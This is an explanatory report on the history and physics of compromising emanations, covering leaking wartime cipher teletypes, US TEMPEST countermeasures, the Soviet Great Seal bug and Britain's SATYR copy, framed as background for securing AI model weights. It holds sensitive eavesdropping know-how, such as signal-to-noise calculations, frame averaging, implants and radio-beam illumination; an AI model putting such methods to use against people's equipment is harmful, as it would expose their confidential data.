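# How states have collected secrets from leaking and bugged equipment, from wartime teletypes to NSA retro-reflectors

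## What compromising emanations are and how they are collected

Compromising emanations are unintended signals from electrical equipment that reveal the information the equipment is processing. They can take the form of radio waves, small currents on a cable, magnetic fields or sound. The official US definition, in the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers any signal that, if intercepted and analyzed, would reveal what a telecommunications or information system was sending, receiving or otherwise handling.

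TEMPEST is the US cover name for compromising emanations and for the work of suppressing them. NIST's *TEMPEST* entry covers the "investigation, study, and control" of these emanations. The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn notes in *Compromising emanations* (2003) that names for classified US military programs are usually random dictionary words, although people have often tried to read TEMPEST as an acronym.

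American engineers discovered compromising emanations from a cipher teletype during the Second World War. Intelligence services have since collected emanations by listening for them, by aiming radio beams at equipment, and by planting devices that make equipment leak. This history matters to AI laboratories because a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are also stored in electrical equipment. Researchers at the policy institute RAND call the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. Security Level 5 (SL5), the most demanding protection proposed for them, should plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Those institutions include agencies whose operations are described in this report.

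### Why a circuit radiates

A digital circuit represents information by switching currents on and off. Each time a current starts or stops in a wire, the wire gives off a brief electromagnetic impulse, as Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006). This is why a radio crackles when somebody flips a light switch nearby. A listener learns only that somebody touched the switch, but in a teletype or a computer the data control the switching, so the pattern of impulses depends on the data. A teletype character, for instance, consists of five on-or-off units, and in early machines each unit produced its own small spike.

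The energy of a short impulse spreads across the radio spectrum, mostly below the inverse of its duration, so an impulse that lasts a billionth of a second covers the range from zero to about one gigahertz. An eavesdropper can therefore catch the impulse in whichever part of the spectrum is quiet at the site. Kuhn puts the usual range for computer video signals at 200 to 800 megahertz. To tell apart two impulses that arrive a tenth of a microsecond apart, the receiver needs a bandwidth of at least 10 megahertz, which is more than a television set has.

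Cables make good accidental antennas. When a current flows out along one wire of a pair and back along the other, the two fields mostly cancel. But some of the current usually returns through the ground or stray capacitance instead. This part, called common-mode current, flows in the same direction in both wires, so the fields add up. By the formulas in Kuhn's 2003 report, at 30 megahertz and with the wires a millimeter apart, a common-mode current produces a field about 3,000 times as strong as the field from an equal current that flows out and back. Common-mode currents are hard to predict, so designers usually have to measure them with a probe clamped around the cable.

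### How the signal leaves the room

In the summer of 1972, an in-house journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, published Jeffrey Friedman's *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an account of compromising emanations that was later released (Schneier, 2009, *The Discovery of TEMPEST*). Friedman writes that these emissions may in some cases travel half a mile or more through open air.

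Wires can carry compromising emanations further. The emanations induce small currents in metal close to the machine, such as signal lines, power cables, telephone lines and water pipes, and Friedman says they can travel a mile or more this way. He gives no measurements behind either figure, and the loss on real wiring varies a great deal. Kuhn cites a study of four homes in and around New York City, in which signals between 1 and 60 megahertz kept about a tenth of their power between outlets on the same circuit and about one ten-thousandth between outlets on different circuits.

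Sound escapes less easily. Keys, relays and printing parts make noise, and NSA analysts found that an ordinary microphone in the same room could record it well enough for them to recover the text. A telephone that was bugged or left off the hook also worked. The method mostly failed from outside the room, and even a sheet of paper between the keyboard and microphone usually spoiled the recording. With a direct line of sight, however, a shotgun microphone like those television crews use at football games worked from hundreds of feet away. Ordinary acoustic tile helped the eavesdropper, because it reduced echoes and made the signal cleaner.

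### Why plaintext equipment and cipher machines are the prize

Encryption protects a message in transit, but the sender has to enter the plaintext (the unencrypted message) into a machine, and the recipient's machine has to decrypt it. An eavesdropper who picks up an emanation from either machine can read the message without breaking the cipher.

Any equipment that handles plaintext can be a target. Friedman lists teletypewriters, duplicating machines, intercoms, fax machines and computers. Cipher machines justify more effort, partly because their owners use them for the messages they most want to protect, and partly because they also contain the key, the secret setting that governs the encryption. A leaked key exposes all the traffic sent under it until the users change it, rather than a single message. In Friedman's account they changed it daily, and he calls the loss of these settings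 the worst thing that can happen from the standpoint of communications security. The clues can be indirect. In a rotor machine, which scrambles letters with turning wheels, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of rotors in motion, so the line carried information about the machine's internal workings.

Cipher machines are also hard to protect. Security engineers call equipment that carries confidential data "red" and equipment that handles or transmits unclassified data "black", and they separate the two with filters and shields. A cipher machine needs connections to both. Its black side sends data out of the building, so if a little of the red signal leaks across inside the case, plaintext can travel out on the same line as the ciphertext.

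### Distance, noise and repetition

A radio signal in free space spreads over the surface of an ever larger sphere. The area of a sphere of radius d is 4πd², so a source that radiates a power P evenly in all directions delivers to each square meter at distance d

S = P / (4πd²)

Under the inverse-square law, received power falls with the square of the distance from the source, so an antenna moved from 10 meters to 100 meters picks up one hundredth of the power. Engineers write such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so ten times the distance reduces the received power by 20 dB. The law does not hold within about a wavelength of the source, which is one meter at 300 megahertz, because the fields there behave less simply.

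Buildings also affect how quickly a signal weakens with distance. Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) collects measurements showing that a double plasterboard wall reduces a signal by 3.8 dB, letting through about two fifths of its power, and 20 centimeters of concrete block reduces it by 7 dB, letting through about one fifth. In one model for offices, a 900-megahertz signal falls by 33 dB, to about one two-thousandth of its power, when the distance on the same floor increases tenfold. A signal can weaken less in a corridor than in open space because the walls guide the wave. Losses vary so much between buildings, and even over a meter within one, that Kuhn advises defenders to count on about 5 dB, the effect of one or two walls.

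A signal's strength matters less to an eavesdropper than its strength relative to the background noise. Machines, vehicles and appliances produce radio noise, and in the survey figures Kuhn uses, the noise power in a business district is about nine times that in the countryside at frequencies up to 250 megahertz. Legal limits on radio interference do not guarantee protection from eavesdropping. Regulators chose them to protect radio and television reception, and an eavesdropper listening in the gaps between stations can use signals far weaker than those that would disturb a broadcast.

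Repetition helps even more, because a computer redraws its screen 60 to 85 times a second, usually with the same content for seconds or minutes. An eavesdropper can record many of these frames, line them up and average them. The signal is the same in each frame, while the noise differs and partly cancels out, so averaging N frames improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of N. Averaging a hundred frames gains 20 dB, which exactly offsets the loss from a tenfold increase in distance, and at 60 frames a second they take less than two seconds to collect.

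Kuhn puts all of this into one formula for the signal-to-noise ratio at the eavesdropper's receiver:

S/N = (E × Gₐ × Gₚ) / (a_d × a_w × Eₙ × f)

E is the field strength at a short reference distance from the equipment. Gₐ is the gain from a directional antenna, and Gₚ is the gain from processing such as averaging. The denominator contains the loss from distance (a_d), the loss from walls (a_w), the background noise (Eₙ) and the noise added by the receiver (f). All the terms are ratios or levels of field strength, which is inversely proportional to distance, while power falls with the square of distance.

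By Kuhn's numbers, moving a receiver from 10 to 100 meters away from a screen and putting a light wall in the way weakens the signal by 25 dB. Replacing a non-directional antenna with a group of six antennas of the type used for rooftop television reception gains 16 dB. The group measures roughly 1.3 by 1.1 by 0.4 meters and fits behind a window or in a small van. Averaging a hundred frames instead of using a single one gains another 20 dB. If the noise is the same at both places, the distant receiver with these improvements has a signal-to-noise ratio 11 dB, or about twelve times, better than the original receiver had at 10 meters.

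Adding repeated copies of a signal together works for a computer screen, but a teletype sends each character only once. The collector therefore has to get closer or find a better path for the signal, such as a wire.

### Passive collection, illumination and implants

Passive collection means receiving what the equipment already gives off, without sending anything at it or changing it, much as someone might follow a neighbor's television program through the wall. The method leaves nothing in the target's rooms for an inspector to find. But the collector has no control over the signal, and better shielding or more background noise may make it impossible to recover.

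Illumination means aiming a radio beam at equipment, or at a planted device, so that the reflected signal carries information. A bicycle reflector works on the same principle. It has no lamp, and drivers see it because it reflects their headlights. If somebody covered and uncovered the reflector in a pattern, a driver could read a message in the blinking. In this report, a retro-reflector is a small planted device that alters the reflection of an outside beam according to the data it taps. NSA papers also call illumination "flooding". Friedman's paper has a section with that heading, but the agency blacked out its text before release.

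A collector who directs a beam at the target does not have to rely on the target's own weak emissions. However, the target may detect the beam, and the reflected signal weakens quickly with distance. Its power falls with the fourth power of the distance when the beam spreads both on the way out and on the way back.

An implant is hardware that somebody secretly adds to equipment or a building to collect information. NIST defines it more narrowly as a device or modification for the unauthorized interception of "information-bearing emanations". Some implants store what they record until somebody retrieves it. Others transmit all the time, which makes them easier to find with a radio receiver. Others save up data and send it in very short radio pulses, called burst transmission, so an inspector who listens between bursts hears nothing.

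Implants can be very hard to see. Microsoft's *Guarding against supply chain attacks* (2020) describes modern ones that attackers attach to chips, hide between the fiberglass layers of a circuit board, or shape to look like legitimate components. Attackers usually alter only a handful of devices, so odd behavior in one machine can pass for an ordinary fault. Implants can also be combined with other methods. A retro-reflector, for example, has to be installed in advance and works only when somebody else points a beam at it.

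### Close access, control zones and masking

All of these methods normally need close access, which means having people or equipment in or near the target's premises, or handling the target's equipment before it is delivered. Journalists often use the term more narrowly. The Press Association's *Close access and spearphishing* (2018) uses it for hackers who get physically near a network to break into it. Collecting emanations normally requires close access because the signal fades into the noise within a few hundred meters. A passive receiver can be across the street, but to install an implant someone has to touch the machine or the building, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

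The obvious defense is to guard a control zone around the equipment so that nobody can place a receiver there. The official term, in NIST's glossary, is now *inspectable space*. A space qualifies if interception from within it is impractical, or if the owner has the legal authority to find and remove anything planted there. The second condition is hard for an embassy to meet, because its staff have no right to search the apartment building opposite. Doubling the zone's radius cuts the signal power at its edge to a quarter, by the inverse-square law. A zone also does little to stop signals leaving along wires and pipes, unless the owner filters them or breaks the metal path.

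Owners who cannot control enough ground may turn to masking, hiding one signal among many similar ones, for example by running several machines at once. The eavesdropper then has to work out which impulse came from which machine. Masking costs little, but it works only if the signals are hard to separate, and those from computer screens are not. Kuhn notes that even two identical computers in the same video mode run at very slightly different speeds, because no two clock crystals match exactly. If an eavesdropper averages the signal at one machine's exact frame rate, that machine's picture stays still, while the other's rolls past and blurs into an even background that he can subtract.

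## Leaking cipher teletypes and the first American countermeasures, 1943 to 1962

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered much of their secret teletype traffic on the 131-B2, which Bell Telephone rented and sold to them. The machine, a mixer, combined each character of a message with a character of random key from a punched paper tape and sent the result down the line. Nobody could have broken this cipher from the ciphertext alone, but the mixer's relays gave off electrical pulses that varied with the plaintext.

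### How the mixer worked

*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973) uses a single letter to explain the cipher. The book collects lectures that David Boak, a specialist in protecting US communications, first gave to NSA interns and other employees in 1966. Each teletype character has five on-or-off units, which allows 2⁵ = 32 different characters. Boak writes these units as pluses and minuses. The mixer compares the message with the key one unit at a time and produces a plus if the two signs match or a minus if they differ.

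| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext (R) | − | + | − | + | − |
| Key from the tape | + | + | − | − | − |
| Ciphertext | − | + | + | − | + |

The ciphertext in this example is the teletype code for P. The recipient's mixer has a copy of the same key tape and recovers R by applying the same rule to the ciphertext and the key.

An eavesdropper who intercepts the P learns nothing about the message. Exactly one key character would have turned each of the 32 characters the sender could have typed into P, and every key character is equally likely on a random tape. This holds only if operators never reuse a stretch of tape. If they do, Boak says, security drops to roughly zero.

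The weakness was in the hardware, because the mixer needed the plaintext in electrical form to combine the two characters. A bank of relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) formed the units of each character. The magnetic field around each electromagnet grew and collapsed whenever its relay operated, and Boak says a suitable antenna nearby could detect every operation. In a simplified example where one relay operates for each plus, only the second and fourth relays operate for the letter R. Since the relays did not all act at the same instant, a listener would see a gap, a spike, a gap, a spike and a gap, and could read the R without the tape.

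A leak from the key side of the mixer would have been just as damaging. Anyone who tapped the line or listened to the radio link already had the ciphertext, and could combine the ciphertext character P with the leaked key character to get the plaintext R, as the recipient did.

### The Bell Labs discovery and the Varick Street test

In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs was testing one of the mixers when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped to a new character. He examined the spikes more closely and found that he could read the message from them.

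Bell had assured the military that the equipment was secure, so it reported the leak to the Signal Corps, which ran the Army's communications. The officers there doubted that anybody could use such tiny pulses outside a laboratory. They reportedly said they could not halt enciphered communications in the middle of a war over a laboratory curiosity, and asked Bell to prove the danger.

The Signal Corps had a cipher center on Varick Street in New York. Bell's engineers set up in a building across the street, about 80 feet away, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they handed over about 75 percent of the plaintext that the center had processed during the recording. According to NSA's 1972 paper, few later analysts matched that speed.

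The engineers did have an advantage that an enemy might have lacked, because their own company supplied the machine. In another lecture, Boak says the best way to attack a cipher machine's emissions is to test a copy thoroughly in a laboratory first, to learn where in the radio spectrum the signals escape and what they look like. An interceptor without this knowledge is much less likely to succeed. An enemy could have gained it by capturing or stealing a mixer, and Boak notes that the US assumed it would lose some machines over their 15 to 20 years of service.

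The evidence for the story of the test is thin. Boak and the 1972 paper tell it in almost the same words, so they amount to one account. Boak began his career shortly after the war and did not witness the events, but he did not have to rely on hearsay alone, because Bell gave NSA some of its wartime memoranda and conference reports.

### The rejected fix and the forgotten problem

The test persuaded the Signal Corps, which asked Bell Labs to investigate and design a modification. In about six months, Bell found that the signals escaped as radio waves through the air, as currents along wires, and as magnetic fields close to the machine. It proposed shielding the machine with metal to contain the radio waves and magnetic fields, filtering the power and signal lines to block stray currents, and masking whatever remained with other signals.

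Bell then built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with both shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps turned it down. To contain the signals, Bell had almost sealed the machine inside a case, so it overheated, was hard to maintain, and kept operators from easily reaching the controls. The Army also could not upgrade existing mixers by sending kits to units in the field, because each mixer would have had to go back for rebuilding.

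Instead, the Signal Corps warned commanders about the problem and advised them to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. If the accounts have this figure right, the zone was too small, because it reached only 50 feet from its center and Bell's engineers had already read the Varick Street traffic from 80 feet.

After the war, most of the people who knew about the problem returned to civilian life, and the files were scattered or destroyed. In 1951, the CIA rediscovered the leak while experimenting with the same 131-B2 mixer. Its engineers read plaintext about a quarter mile down the signal line, which was supposed to carry only ciphertext. They reported this to the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the forerunner of NSA.

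The discovery may also have encouraged the CIA to look for similar leaks in other countries' communications. Invention & Technology's *The Berlin Spy Tunnel Affair* credits Carl Nelson, of the CIA's Office of Communications, with finding that American cipher machines sent a faint echo of the uncoded message along with the coded one, which seems to be the 1951 finding. The article links it to the CIA's interest in tapping cables in Vienna that carried Soviet communications, an idea that Nelson promoted.

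### Two hundred feet or ten machines

AFSA fitted filters to the mixers' power and signal lines. These worked fairly well against signals on wires but did nothing to stop the radio waves. AFSA therefore wrote to all US signals-intelligence stations, telling each to control a zone of 200 feet in every direction around its cipher center, run at least ten teletype machines at once, or obtain a waiver for operational necessity.

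Boak dates the letter to November 1953, with a question mark. The date is probably wrong, because AFSA no longer existed by then. NSA's *COLD WAR I* records that President Truman created NSA in 1952.

AFSA chose 200 feet because it thought this was the largest zone most stations could maintain. It knew that reading the signals from that far away would be very difficult with the instruments of the time, but nobody had measured whether interception became impractical at that distance. By the inverse-square law, moving from 80 feet to 200 feet cuts the received power to about one sixth, a loss of 8 dB. This is only half the gain from Kuhn's group of six rooftop antennas.

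The rule of ten machines was a form of masking. At 100 words a minute, a teletype handles about ten characters, or fifty units, a second. Ten machines handle five hundred units a second, so their spikes overlap. The rule suited large stations, which ran that many machines anyway. A small detachment with one or two teletypes had to control the ground around it or ask for a waiver.

Boak reports that five copies of the same model could radiate at different frequencies and strengths. Ten machines might therefore have hidden one another's signals less well than if they had been identical, because an interceptor could tune his receiver to a frequency where one machine stood out.

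### The five phenomena and the attempts to suppress them

While AFSA and then NSA dealt with the mixer, their engineers tested every other cipher machine they had. All of them radiated strongly. The engineers also found two more ways that information leaked, power-line modulation and sound, in addition to the three that Bell had identified.

The radio waves from teletypes were hard to shield because they ranged from almost zero frequency up to gigahertz, and a shield that stops one part of this range can let another through. They also changed from day to day as humidity varied and relay contacts became pitted. Engineers therefore tried to make the signals less informative. They modified teletypes so that all the relays operated at once and produced one large spike per character instead of five small ones. But the size of the spike still varied by character, so analysts could still read it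 quickly.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each relay that operates adds the same amount to the spike. Its height then gives the number of pluses in the character, from zero to five. The number of characters with k pluses is

C(5, k) = 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1 for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

A single height therefore narrows the 32 possible characters to at most ten, and to about eight on average if all characters are equally common. In real text some characters are more common than others, which helps the analyst. The teletype alphabet also helps, because only E, T, the space and the two codes that start a new line have a single plus. The word "the" followed by a space produces heights of 1, 2, 1 and 1, and an analyst who sees that sequence repeatedly in English traffic will soon guess the word. Real relays also differ slightly in strength, so two characters with the same number of pluses can give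 spikes of different heights.

The engineers next tried a "balanced" system with ten wires, designed to make every character radiate identically. It presumably paired the wire for each unit of the character code with an opposite, so that one wire in each pair was active and every character used exactly five. In practice, they could not achieve and maintain the balance. They also tried replacing electrical signals with hydraulic pressure, but gave up because the equipment was too cumbersome.

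Filters worked better against currents on wires than anything did against radio waves. But a filter on the signal line has to let the ciphertext through while blocking plaintext that may lie at nearby frequencies. Filters that could do this over the wide range of frequencies involved were large, heavy and expensive.

Virtually every circuit in a cipher machine produced magnetic fields, which engineers found extremely hard to suppress. Even strong fields disappeared within about 30 feet, so they mattered only where an interceptor could get very close, such as in the next room of an embassy.

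Voltage fluctuations on the power line, known as power-line modulation, revealed how many rotors a cipher machine was turning. The KL-7, a rotor machine that US and NATO forces began to use widely in 1955, turned between two and seven rotors after each letter, in a pattern that depended on the daily key. An analyst could use the counts to test guesses about the key, though they did not reveal the letters themselves. If he had a way to try candidate settings, and a wrong one predicted the right count by luck one time in three, only about one wrong setting in 3.5 billion (3²⁰) would still fit after twenty letters. The engineers tried to isolate the machines from the power line with batteries and with motor generators, which use a mains-powered motor to generate fresh current, but neither worked very well.

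The problem of sound had a similar history to the first one. In the late 1940s, an American specialist named Ryon Page was walking past the cipher center at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia, when he heard the rotor machines working inside. He wondered what an enemy could do with a count of the moving rotors. Analysts concluded that such a count would harm security but filed their assessment away, and engineers returned to the subject only years later. In one test, they placed a small cipher machine, the KL-15, a few feet from a telephone handset at Fort Meade in Maryland and recorded it from another handset about 25 miles away in Washington. Each key still had its own recognizable sound in the recording, even though the telephone system had encrypted and decrypted the call.

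The only dependable protection was to keep microphones and telephones away from the equipment, and US officials could not guarantee this in embassies. American inspectors found microphones in buildings in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

Boak describes another danger that worried NSA because it did not require an interceptor to come close. If a cipher machine fed a radio transmitter, traces of the plaintext might leak into the transmitter and travel as far as the ciphertext, or slightly alter the shape or timing of the ciphertext pulses. A foreign service could then record the broadcasts at home and study them with its best laboratory equipment. NSA had its own stations collect American transmissions and checked them for such traces over several years. Boak says NSA had no proven case of a real message compromised this way.

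### The low-voltage fix and its slow adoption

The Naval Research Laboratory produced the first big improvement in late 1956. Its engineers reduced the signals at their source instead of trying to contain them. They ran the critical parts of the machine at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and at microamperes instead of milliamperes.

NSA put the new circuit into several hundred one-time tape mixers, along with some shielding and filters. Boak reports that components with a theoretical range of half a mile or so were now undetectable beyond 20 feet. That is roughly what one would expect from physics. In free space, with the same receiver and background noise, the range at which a signal can be picked up is proportional to its field strength. If the field fell by a factor of 60, as the voltage did, a signal readable at half a mile would be readable only within 44 feet. If it fell by a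 factor of about 1,000, as the current did, the range would be under 3 feet.

Users objected because they feared the lower voltages would make the equipment unreliable, especially when the teletypes stood some distance from the cipher machine or when several ran from one circuit. NSA gave in and built its next machines to let users choose high or low voltage. Almost all installations went without full suppression. Even the network that carried urgent intelligence reports, over which NSA had more technical control than over any other, did not use the low-voltage circuits throughout.

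In 1958, the US armed forces agreed on a written policy. Its objective was to avoid processing classified information on equipment that radiated beyond the area a typical installation controlled, and it set the normal limit at 50 feet. This figure was also somewhat arbitrary, but designers needed a number to work to. The policy came with no funding or deadline. Canada and the United Kingdom adopted it in 1959.

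Tests then showed that the problem extended beyond cipher machines to office equipment. In 1960, the government board responsible for communications security set up a permanent committee on compromising emanations. US intelligence agencies wanted to standardize on the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that could also punch tapes and cards. They asked the board for advice, and the committee had the machine tested. Ordinary teletypes and mixers were hard to read from much beyond 200 feet, but field teams could usually read Flexowriters from more than 1,000 feet, and from as far as 3,200 feet, even amid heavy electrical noise.

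A test in Washington gave a similar result. Engineers drove a van full of receivers away from an NSA building where dozens of machines were running, including a Justowriter, which was used to prepare manuals. At a gas station about 600 feet away, most of the other signals had disappeared, but the engineers could still read the Justowriter. They estimated that its signal would have carried another few blocks.

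The committee recommended against using existing Flexowriters for classified work overseas. In the United States, it would allow them only for Confidential information, the lowest classification, and only inside a 400-foot zone, unless the machine was in a shielded room. Most users could not afford to comply. Boak says the CIA stopped using the machines, while most signals-intelligence sites kept using them under waivers.

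### Signs that others knew

American officials had reason to think that the Soviet Union also understood the problem. In 1954, Soviet authorities published detailed standards for suppressing radio interference. The limits were much stricter for teletypes and other communications equipment than for industrial motors or diathermy machines, which heat a patient's tissue with radio-frequency current. Teletypes produced much less radio noise than those machines, so a regulator concerned only with interference would seem to have had less reason to restrict them.

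The standards are suggestive but not conclusive. Teletypes often stand close to sensitive radio receivers, so the strict limits might have been meant only to prevent interference. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *The Origin of TEMPEST* concludes that the Soviets clearly recognized the hazard. Even if they did, protecting their own teletypes would not show that they were listening to anyone else's.

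The other sign came from Japan in 1962. An officer in a very small US intelligence detachment was making a routine inspection of the 200-foot zone around his cipher center. A hospital controlled by the Japanese government stood across the street, about 100 feet away. He noticed a dipole, a simple two-armed antenna, carefully hidden under the eaves of a carport on the side of the hospital, with wires running through the solid wall into the building. The hospital roof held many television antennas, all pointed toward Tokyo except one, which pointed at the cipher center.

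The officer reported the find through the Army Security Agency to NSA and received orders to examine the dipole antenna closely and perhaps recover it. Counterintelligence officers tried to watch the carport overnight, but by the next day the antenna was gone.

Neither Boak nor the 1972 paper identifies who put it there. The hospital's ownership does not prove that Japan was responsible, since a foreign service could have placed an agent on the staff. Nobody recovered a receiver or a recording, so there is no evidence of what the listeners obtained, if anything. The disappearance suggests that somebody had noticed the Americans' interest.

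In the 1973 text, Boak estimated that foreign services were probably attacking a few American installations in this way, "but very few of them". He judged from NSA's field tests of US sites that any success was fragmentary, came at great cost and usually carried considerable risk. A foreign service could get more for less effort by stealing keys, recruiting insiders or listening to unenciphered American messages. He expected foreign services to turn more to emanations as the United States closed off those easier routes.

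## The Great Seal bug and its Western copies, 1945 to the 1960s

On August 4, 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. He hung it in the library of his residence, Spaso House, where it stayed until 1952. The carving contained a microphone with no wires or battery. Soviet eavesdroppers listened through it by aiming a radio beam at the house, and it transmitted only while the beam was on.

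The date of the gift comes from NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum note. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) also mentions accounts that put it in July or even February 1945. The bug's inventor, Lev Termen, built it in a Soviet prison laboratory. Known in the West as Léon Theremin, he had already invented the electronic musical instrument of that name.

### Discovery and disclosure

The first warnings came by accident. In 1951, a British officer monitoring Soviet military aircraft by radio heard the voice of the British air attaché in Moscow. An engineer searched the embassy and found no microphone, but he reported strong radio signals while the bug was operating. An American monitor then overheard a conversation that seemed to come from the library at Spaso House. Two State Department inspectors searched there and found nothing.

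One of them, Joseph Bezjian, suspected the Soviets had known he was coming. In September 1952, he sent his equipment ahead and returned as an ordinary house guest. The new ambassador, George Kennan, dictated a supposedly classified memo in the library while Bezjian and an embassy officer, Sam Janey, listened from the attic. They heard Kennan's voice within moments, according to NSA's *"The Thing" and I*.

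Bezjian then searched the library with a receiver that responded to any strong radio signal across a wide band. The signal seemed to come from the wall behind the seal, but it stopped when he took the seal down. He pried the carving open, found the device and slept with it under his pillow that night. The State Department's official history dates the discovery to September 12. Reuvers and Simons prefer September 10, because an internal FBI memo already mentioned it on September 11.

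It is unclear how much the Soviets learned. Secretary of State George Marshall used the library as an office during a conference in 1947, and the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer writes that Marshall discussed policy toward the Soviet Union within range of the bug. The Correspondent, a Dutch magazine, quotes a Soviet participant who later claimed that the operation had produced "specific and very important information". But Kennan wrote that American diplomats in Moscow had long assumed they were being overheard, so they may have held their most sensitive conversations elsewhere.

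The US government kept the discovery secret. The *Washington Evening Star* outlined the story in March 1953, including the radio beam, but the article attracted little attention. The newspaper also claimed that the British had found a similar device in their ambassador's office. The captured bug had the serial number 11, which suggests that the Soviets had made others.

The United States finally disclosed the bug for diplomatic reasons. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Soviet Union accused the United States of aggression in the United Nations Security Council. On May 26, the US ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, opened a carved seal in front of the council and pointed out the antenna inside. According to the CIA, the device was a replica. The next day, seven members voted against the Soviet resolution.

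### How the device worked

The bug was a small copper cylinder with a silver-plated interior and a 22.8-centimeter rod antenna extending from its side. It weighed 31 grams. A hollow metal chamber like this is called a resonant cavity. It responds strongly to radio waves at one frequency, much as a bottle produces a particular note when somebody blows across the top.

A metal membrane 6.35 micrometers thick closed one end of the cylinder. Behind it was a flat disc, about 230 micrometers away by one report. Sound entered through tiny holes in the wood under the eagle's beak and made the membrane vibrate. The membrane and disc formed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and its capacitance rose as the gap between them narrowed. The resonant frequency of such a circuit is

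f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the capacitance is in the gap. If a sound narrows the gap by one thousandth, C rises by about one thousandth and f falls by half that proportion. At 1,700 megahertz, this is a shift of about 0.85 megahertz.

The eavesdroppers kept their beam at a fixed frequency. As speech moved the cavity's resonance toward and away from that frequency, the antenna reflected the beam more or less strongly. The strength of the reflection followed the sound, as in AM radio, so a receiver outside could turn the reflection back into speech.

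The beam supplied all the device's energy, so it needed no battery and could work for years without maintenance. When the beam was off, the device emitted no signal for a receiver to pick up, and it had no wires for an inspector to trace. NSA calls it "virtually impossible" to detect in that state.

An inspector could still have found the bug by opening the carving or using his own radio beam. Within a month of the discovery, the Naval Research Laboratory supplied the State Department with a transmitter covering 65 to 3,000 megahertz, a sound source to make any membrane vibrate, and a receiver. But using the whole set would have revealed the search to the eavesdroppers. It was safer to wait for them to turn on their own beam and then search with only the receiver.

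### The disagreement over frequency

Silicon Chip, an electronics magazine, puts the beam at 330 megahertz, while Electronics Illustrated's *Russian Spy Radio in U.S. Embassy* (1962) put it at 1,600. The FBI's laboratory examined the device and found that it worked between 1,650 and 1,800 megahertz.

The lowest figure may come from mistakenly assuming that the antenna was a quarter of a wavelength long, as many rod antennas are. At that ratio, its length of 22.8 centimeters corresponds to about 330 megahertz. The FBI concluded that the antenna was one and a half wavelengths long, which gives about 1,780 megahertz after a typical 10 percent correction for effects at the ends of the rod.

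Writers also disagree about the reflection's frequency. Hugh Griffiths of University College London notes that in some accounts the bug returned a harmonic, a multiple of the beam's frequency. This would have made the reflection easier to separate from the much stronger beam. One published analysis proposed a beam at 567 megahertz and a reflection at three times that. Reuvers and Simons object that the cavity would have needed something like an oxidized contact to triple the frequency, and that such a contact would have been hard to reproduce reliably.

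The FBI's technical report, which the bureau declassified in 2019, settles the question for the captured device, because FBI engineers found that the beam and the reflection had the same frequency. They had to replace a torn membrane before testing, which could have changed the tuning slightly, but hardly from 330 to 1,700 megahertz.

### Why the reflection fades so quickly

Suppose a transmitter sends out power P through an antenna that concentrates it by a factor G, the gain. By the inverse-square law, the power passing through each square meter at a distance d is PG / (4πd²). The device reflects as much power as falls on an area σ, which radar engineers call its cross-section. That power spreads out in turn on the way back, so it has to be divided by 4πd² again. A receiving antenna with an effective area A therefore collects

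P_received = (P × G × σ × A) / ((4π)² × d⁴)

This is the radar equation. The received power equals the transmitted power times the antenna gain, the device's cross-section and the receiving area, divided by the spreading on the way to the device and back. Each trip contributes a factor of d², so the denominator contains d⁴ when the transmitter and receiver are in the same place. If they are at different distances d₁ and d₂ from the device, it contains d₁² × d₂² instead, so moving either one closer also increases the received power.

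The FBI tested the bug over 23 meters. Moving both the transmitter and receiver to 230 meters would reduce the received power to one ten-thousandth. The eavesdropper can compensate with a stronger beam, but doubling the distance takes 16 times the power, and a stronger beam is easier for the target to notice.

The fourth-power law also meant that the Soviets had to put their equipment close to the house. According to NSA's museum note, they used a van parked outside. Reuvers and Simons think a nearby building is more likely, since a van would have attracted attention over seven years.

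### The British copy, SATYR

By December 1952, the FBI had two working replicas of the bug, and the US Army's Signal Corps had built another that worked at 1,100 megahertz. In Britain, Peter Wright, an engineer at the Marconi Company, developed a version called SATYR for MI5, the domestic security service. He later joined MI5 and described the work in his memoir, *Spycatcher*, whose reliability is disputed.

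Wright says that the Americans did not understand the device and asked Britain for help, and that he worked out how it operated in ten weeks. FBI papers contradict the first part of his account. Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* suggests that officials probably kept the American findings from him.

SATYR took about 18 more months. Its transmitting and receiving antennas looked like ordinary umbrellas. Wright demonstrated the system from an office at MI5's headquarters in London, with the bug in a flat around the corner, and he says it even picked up the sound of a key turning in the door.

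Wright says the Americans ordered 12 sets, then copied the drawings and made 20 more. DeYoung (1987), in *British Spy Agency Criticized*, summarizes Wright's manuscript as saying that the Americans wanted the devices for use in Soviet-bloc embassies. Wright seems to have believed that the CIA was the buyer, but Crypto Museum doubts this in *SATYR* because MI5's contact on the matter was probably the FBI. The FBI ordered some British devices for evaluation in 1953, but this does not confirm Wright's numbers.

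DeYoung also reports Wright's claim that Britain used the device against the Soviet embassy and consulate in London, and against the Hungarian, Polish, Egyptian, Cypriot and Indonesian missions. Crypto Museum, again drawing on Wright's memoir, describes two operations in detail, and neither produced anything useful. In 1957, Wright helped the Canadian police install two devices in a wall of a future Polish diplomatic building in Montreal. The Poles soon had the wall replaced, and an informant later told the police that the Soviets had warned the Poles.

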